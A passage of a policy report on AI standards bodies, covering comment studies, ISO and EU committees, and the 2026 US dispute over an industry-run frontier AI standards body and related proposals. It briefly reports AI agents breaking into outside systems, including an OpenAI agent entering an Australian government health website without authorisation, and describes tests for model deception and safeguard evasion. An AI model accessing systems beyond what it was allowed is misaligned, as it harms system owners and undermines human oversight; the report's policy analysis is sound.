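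Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with the associations supplying the legal and official evidence.

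About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of the self-citations. In a smaller exploratory comparison of research articles, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints (papers not yet formally reviewed), compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. But a citation count misses private technical information. A developer that reveals an unpublished test result in one sentence may tell an agency more than a professor who cites thirty papers, yet that sentence adds nothing to the count. The study also cannot show what companies left out, which was the main concern of the experts who discussed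 information management.

Weaker groups can contribute more easily through written comments than through committees, because anyone can send a comment without first learning the procedures. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in a standards committee. Another contrasted well-paid corporate specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. A body that relied more on written comments might therefore hear from a wider range of people, but it would have to read those comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

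### Dividing the work by speed

Roberts and Ziosi used their interviews to ask which institutions should write which standards. Their test case was fairness in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which shows why formal standards bodies struggle with new technology. Researchers had developed methods for finding bias in a system that sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject". But a chatbot produces text on any subject, for users in many countries, and its developer may update it before a committee has agreed how to test it, since a new ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months.

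Some disagreements are also about values. One American rule of thumb treats hiring as potentially discriminatory if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. An interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies such as ISO and IEC write general standards for well-understood, or "trailing-edge", problems. These standards would mostly cover procedures and management, such as how a company decides when to test a system. Faster institutions, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, including the tests themselves. Formal partnerships between the two groups would reduce contradictions and leave companies less room for forum shopping.

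Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is to let new organisations replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards to make their products work together, and AI companies don't need safety standards for that, so Roberts and Ziosi think the formal bodies' links with governments and auditors are still useful. The second is to speed up the formal bodies. This could weaken the careful procedures that give them their authority, and ISO's fast tracks already risk corporate capture because drafts receive less scrutiny.

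Bringing in more people also slows the process. Interviewees said that newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the committee had almost settled. This is another reason to give urgent technical work to smaller groups, although that work will then get less outside scrutiny.

The weak point of the proposal's divided structure is that the details often determine how strict a standard is. For example, a formal body might require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but let an industry consortium choose the test. Campaign groups could win a demanding general standard, and the consortium could then choose an easy test. To prevent this, the general standard would need to limit the consortium's choice, for example by requiring independent testers and a minimum amount of effort to draw out dangerous abilities.

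Competition could also return at the lower level if a safety institute and a consortium published different tests for the same ability and the general standard accepted either. Developers could then choose the easier test. Roberts and Ziosi found that relations between formal bodies and the safety institutes appeared weak, so it is unclear who would prevent this.

The European standards from CEN-CENELEC will test the proposal. The Commission's checklist for them includes clear requirements and reproducible tests. Roberts and Ziosi do not think formal bodies can supply that much detail for advanced AI, and they expect the standards to need more detailed technical work alongside them.

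### Experts and governments from rival states

Nora von Ingersleben-Seip argued in 2023 that technical experts from rival states such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. She attributed the difference to who belongs to the organisations setting the standards, what subjects they deal with and what their members stand to gain from agreement. She described her evidence as preliminary.

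Experts have continued to cooperate. Roberts and Ziosi report that the ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standard-setting process they had worked on. But countries in the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain. Some large AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent when the interviews took place, so broad agreement in the committee did not mean that the companies building frontier models had agreed.

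More recent work suggests that governments don't leave the technical questions to experts once a standard has legal effect. Hennessy and Mügge found that the European Commission was unusually active in the working groups on AI, especially on fundamental rights. World trade rules encourage countries to base their regulations on international standards but let them depart from one that would not achieve a legitimate aim, as the EU has already done with AI.

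### Two standards on the same subject

The closest to a direct comparison is in quality management, where both the international committee and JTC 21 have written standards. The international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came first. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

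Companies may have held most of the places on JTC 21, but those pushing for the international standard did not get what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the committee agreed to go through the international text line by line and replace whatever didn't fit the Act. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The Commission also judged the international standard unsuitable, partly because it and the Act define risk differently.

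A second body was useful here because, according to the expert on both committees, nobody had challenged the international definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The definition would have allowed a company to weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. However, companies now face two standards on the same subject, and the European one took longer than adopting the existing text would have.

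This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of having two bodies instead of one. JTC 21 had to satisfy the AI Act and the international committee did not, so the law may explain the difference between their standards. If the EU had asked the international committee to write a standard for the Act, that committee might have changed its definition too. The two committees also share members and drafts. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones, so JTC 21 often started from the international committee's work.

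None of these studies observes the same standard being set under both structures, with the same law and interest groups. They can document who took part, what participants complained about and why a standard was late. But they cannot show how strict EN 18286 would have been if JTC 21 had faced a rival for the Commission's approval, or whether ISO/IEC 42001 would have been stricter if its drafters had known that a second committee would examine it.

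## The 2026 dispute over a single industry body in the United States

American frontier developers have no equivalent of JTC 21, because no federal law requires them to meet a safety standard. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to set up a single body to write standards for the most advanced models. At first they wanted the government to oversee it, but when the White House could not agree on a plan, they began to organise one without that oversight.

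### A cancelled order and improvised controls

In May, Donald Trump dropped an executive order on the day he was due to sign it. The order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days. The draft stated that it created no mandatory approval requirement. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly called the president to warn that the order would slow innovation, and he worried that a voluntary review might later become compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk and Meta denied this and said the conversations with Trump came after his decision.

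Other officials wanted more oversight. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared AI-led cyberattacks on the banking system, and that he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were unhappy about the cancellation.

The government soon intervened anyway. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A developer facing such intervention has a commercial reason to want a formal process, even a demanding one, because a 30-day test is easier to plan around than a surprise order.

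### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

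The process would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that passes the threshold counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
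4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

At first the body would consult the developers when developing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to do well on the particular questions. This would make the results more like the verifiable evidence in the models of lobbying. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if it judged one necessary.

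Models below the threshold would be exempt, which would protect start-ups and universities. But Hassabis also wants the benchmarks to keep pace with advancing capabilities. Suppose one of the best models of 2026 can help an amateur make a pathogen, and a start-up releases an equally capable model in 2028. If the threshold has risen with the frontier, the start-up's model would be exempt even though it is just as dangerous. If the threshold has stayed at its 2026 level, the body would have to test models from a growing number of small developers as well as the leading companies.

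Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the administration were going well and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the proposal, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent".

The three companies still disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their plans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries. All three proposals include a central body, but only Amodei's gives a government agency the immediate power to stop a model.

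### What FINRA has that the AI plan lacks

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerages, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that "essentially farms out oversight to Finra" (Claims Journal, 2026).

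FINRA membership is nominally voluntary, but federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore cannot move to a more lenient rival. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA is also an example of consolidation. It was formed in 2007, when the brokers' self-regulator merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised member firms. The two had examined many of the same large brokerages under separate rulebooks.

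An AI body without government backing would have none of this legal support. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a test went badly. FINRA also oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can lose one without much harm. An AI body would depend on a handful of members, as would private regulators in a regulatory market for frontier models.

Critics also draw on financial history to argue against copying even the full FINRA model. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. On that view, FINRA works as well as it does because it operates within a larger system of securities law, and AI has no comparable system.

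### The White House draft stalls

Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. Lawfare, which describes that report, notes that Google had already proposed a similar structure, called "FARO", in June. The SEC was an odd choice in one respect, because it specializes in protecting investors and has no particular knowledge of pathogens or hacking.

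A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August, progress had reportedly stopped (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*).

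The most detailed account of what happened next is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 (Li Jia) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that summarises reporting by The Information. According to the article, the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

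### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

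Li lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

Most of these concern procedures. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does so, but some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted to add tests.

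How SAFA and CAISI divide this work could matter a great deal because, as in the earlier capture example, a second body is a safeguard if a developer must satisfy both, but a loophole if a pass from either is enough. A body that the industry funds and runs is also probably easier to capture than that example assumes.

The group had also not settled which developers the standards would cover. It did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards later if their models crossed a threshold that SAFA would set. The group had discussed possible leaders from both parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was Joe Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises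 CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering.

Stan found that reports of the plan described no enforcement powers. SAFA might expel a member, publish its failure or refuse to recognise its auditor, but these measures would work only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

In December 2026 SAFA still appears to be a plan. A news aggregator reported a launch in early October, but neither the three companies nor any major news organisation seems to have confirmed it. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a self-regulator like FINRA among the ideas being "floated".

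### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

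The one-page document asks each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, although IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws".

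Unlike Hassabis's proposal, the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors ran entirely different tests. This may be why Meta and Nvidia could accept it after opposing a new regulator. The promised meetings might eventually produce common standards, which would overlap with SAFA's.

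### Why companies disagree about a single body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic argue that frontier models have become dangerous enough to need outside testing, and that testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. A single well-funded body could avoid having several bodies compete for the same specialists, and it could compare models from different companies using the same tests. These are reasonable arguments for a single testing laboratory, but not for letting the companies being tested control it.

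Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Amodei, who in September called for the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg's argument has some merit when an unsafe product would drive away customers, but much less when the product harms people who are not customers.

Huang said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use to train and run models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. That does not make him wrong, but a standards body would have to allow for that interest, as it would for a leading developer's interest in rules that its rivals struggle to meet.

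Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere also releases open-weight models, and some safety standards would make that difficult.

Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier answers part of this complaint, since a smaller developer would not have to pay for tests. But he also says that designation as a frontier laboratory would carry "significant prestige". If banks or government departments treated it as a mark of quality, an ineligible company with a safe but less capable model could lose business. The threshold could therefore hurt small companies below it as well as those above it, which would have to pay for tests.

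Smaller companies had already complained about their lack of access. In early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Without seeing the rules, they could hardly point out which ones would exclude them.

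Others object to any arrangement that leaves safety mainly to the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding rules, and Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart call for a new federal agency to enforce safety testing and oversee competition and data protection. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers would miss much of the problem, because AI companies also depend on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. Their agency would also be a single body, but Congress would define its duties and companies would have to obey it.

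### Coordination and antitrust law

A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't. Two developers might each be willing to wait a month, but only if the other does too. They could agree to wait together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards.

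Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate, he warned that this could look like "moat digging", in which companies already at the frontier use the rules to keep others out.

Companies generally do not need an antitrust exemption to write a technical standard together. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a common test for bioweapons risk would have obvious benefits. An agreement to train models more slowly or release them later is riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that their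 ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering.

Another Supreme Court case shows how companies can misuse a consolidated standards body. In 1980 a private association considered allowing plastic conduit for wiring in its electrical code, which many American states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, who argued that plastic was unsafe, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court held that the steel makers were not immune from an antitrust suit. Because so many governments relied on one code, a few votes in one meeting could shut a rival product out of much of the country.

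In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those commissions. An AI self-regulator under close federal supervision might have had a similar defence, if Congress had provided for it. SAFA would have no supervisor, so its founders need a waiver more than they would have under Hassabis's original plan, and the public would have less assurance about how they used it.

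A waiver could cover only some kinds of cooperation. For example, it might let developers share details of a dangerous flaw and agree on how to test for it, but not discuss prices or release dates. Such a waiver would meet much of Ferguson's objection, but it would not permit the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions, which is both the strongest safety argument for a waiver and the kind of cooperation most like a cartel.

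### Alternatives with other structures

The existing alternative is CAISI's voluntary testing. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law. According to Tam in *United States*, the bills include independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

The FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organisations check developers' safety practices. This resembles a regulatory market or Ball's system of private certifiers. As in those proposals, the effect would depend on who approves the organisations and who picks one for each developer. The Gujarat experiment suggests that an agency should assign the organisations to developers.

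In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By comparison, garages that test cars in New York need a licence. Under the draft, there would be no licence to revoke if an evaluator did poor work, so developers and their customers would have to judge the evaluators themselves. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

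State laws already form a kind of competing system, but a developer must comply with the law in every state where it operates and cannot choose the easiest. Tam describes a California law that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A national body might replace these requirements, which is one of its attractions for developers and one of its risks for the public.

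Australia announced a more conventional regulator on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent entered a government health website without authorisation. The regulator would enforce duties on every frontier company operating in the country, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published draft legislation, a starting date or the thresholds that would determine which companies are covered.

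The announcement also sets no limits on how officials may use the information in an incident report. A company that expects its report to become evidence against it has a reason not to file one, as in the models where disclosure harms the party that discloses. The promised "significant penalties" could outweigh that reason, but only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of discovering hidden incidents.

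| Arrangement | Structure | What decides which standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis's proposal** | One body under federal oversight | The developer's choice at first, then a condition of selling in the United States |
| **SAFA** | One industry body, which might overlap with CAISI | The developer's choice to join, unless a government or buyer demands it |
| **White House Accord** | Separate controls and auditors at each company, with plans for common standards | The developer's choice |
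| **CAISI** | One government testing centre | The developer's choice to give access |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Several verification organisations | Depends on who selects the organisation and whether one verdict is enough |
| **Anthropic's leaked bill** | Several evaluators without licences | Depends on who selects the evaluator |
| **State laws** | Several governments with overlapping rules | A duty to meet all that apply |
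| **Australia's plan** | One national regulator | A duty for every frontier company operating there |

### Whose evidence a single body would hear

The three founders of SAFA agree that a common testing system is needed, but they agree less on what it should require. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that OpenAI, Google and Cohere signed an open letter supporting open-source AI during the summer, while Anthropic did not. A proposal to restrict the release of model weights could therefore divide the founders, with OpenAI and Google on the same side as Cohere, their critic.

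The larger disagreement is between the founders and groups outside the plan. Meta and Nvidia have opposed new regulation, while campaigners want more than the founders have offered. Those inside the working group are mostly aligned. The founders have so far designed SAFA without the groups most likely to contradict them, so it lacks the opposing experts that Krishna and Morgan's model favours.

The founders also hold most of the private technical information. CAISI and outside evaluators such as METR have seen some of it, but Cohere and most campaign groups have not. Putting Cohere on the board would help SAFA learn how a rule affects small developers, but SAFA still could not tell whether a founder's bioweapons test was any good unless someone independent could repeat it. Hassabis's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but he does not mention seats for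 consumers, workers or others who might be harmed.

Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release, which would provide another source of expertise. A rival has the skill to find a flaw and may gain if the flaw delays a competitor. Two developers can therefore have opposing interests in whether a particular model is approved, even if they agree on how strict the general standard should be. But if OpenAI tests Google's model this month and Google tests OpenAI's the next, each has a reason to be lenient with the other. Secret tests, random assignment and a second check by CAISI would make such a bargain harder to keep.

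### How the dispute fits the models

The companies first asked for a federally overseen body, which does not look like ordinary forum shopping, and turned to a private one when the White House would not create it. One possible reason, from Lerner and Tirole's model, is that a developer may want a tough certifier when it has to persuade a doubtful audience. By September, the developers faced doubtful audiences in Washington and elsewhere, after two government interventions and a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. But in the model, a sponsor chooses an existing certifier of known strictness. SAFA's founders are designing the certifier themselves, and nobody can judge its strictness until it publishes a standard.

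The collapse of the May order and the stalling of the August draft are closer to Groll and O'Halloran's model, in which an industry weakens a rule by applying pressure rather than by revealing facts. The main reported objections were that reviews would slow innovation and might become mandatory, and officials did not need private test results to understand either one. But accounts of who persuaded Trump conflict, and his dismissal of AI warnings as "hoaxes" suggests he may not have needed much persuading.

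Anthropic's statements are consistent with the theory that it was speaking to two audiences, but they don't prove it. In July Amodei publicly supported an agency that could block a release from its first day. The bill Anthropic circulated privately would have required the government to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. A company that wants to reassure the public and win over reluctant legislators has a reason to tell them different things. But Anthropic may simply have written the strongest bill it thought Congress would pass. After the draft was published, safety advocates could compare the two positions, and Anthropic agreed to revise part of the bill.

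Fischer and Lyon's model of rival labels is mildly favourable to SAFA. In the model, an industry label does harm when it draws companies away from a stricter one, and American developers have no stricter national label to leave. The model does not cover whether an industry label makes legislation less likely, which many of SAFA's critics fear. The White House gave that fear some support when it told the companies to agree among themselves first, because this made government action wait for private action.

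The dispute cannot show whether one body would learn more or set stricter standards than several would, because SAFA has not published a standard and no rival has written one for the same models. If SAFA starts testing models that CAISI also tests, researchers could compare the results, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners. Both bodies would have to record their verdicts before seeing each other's, and the developers would have to let the researchers publish the disagreements.
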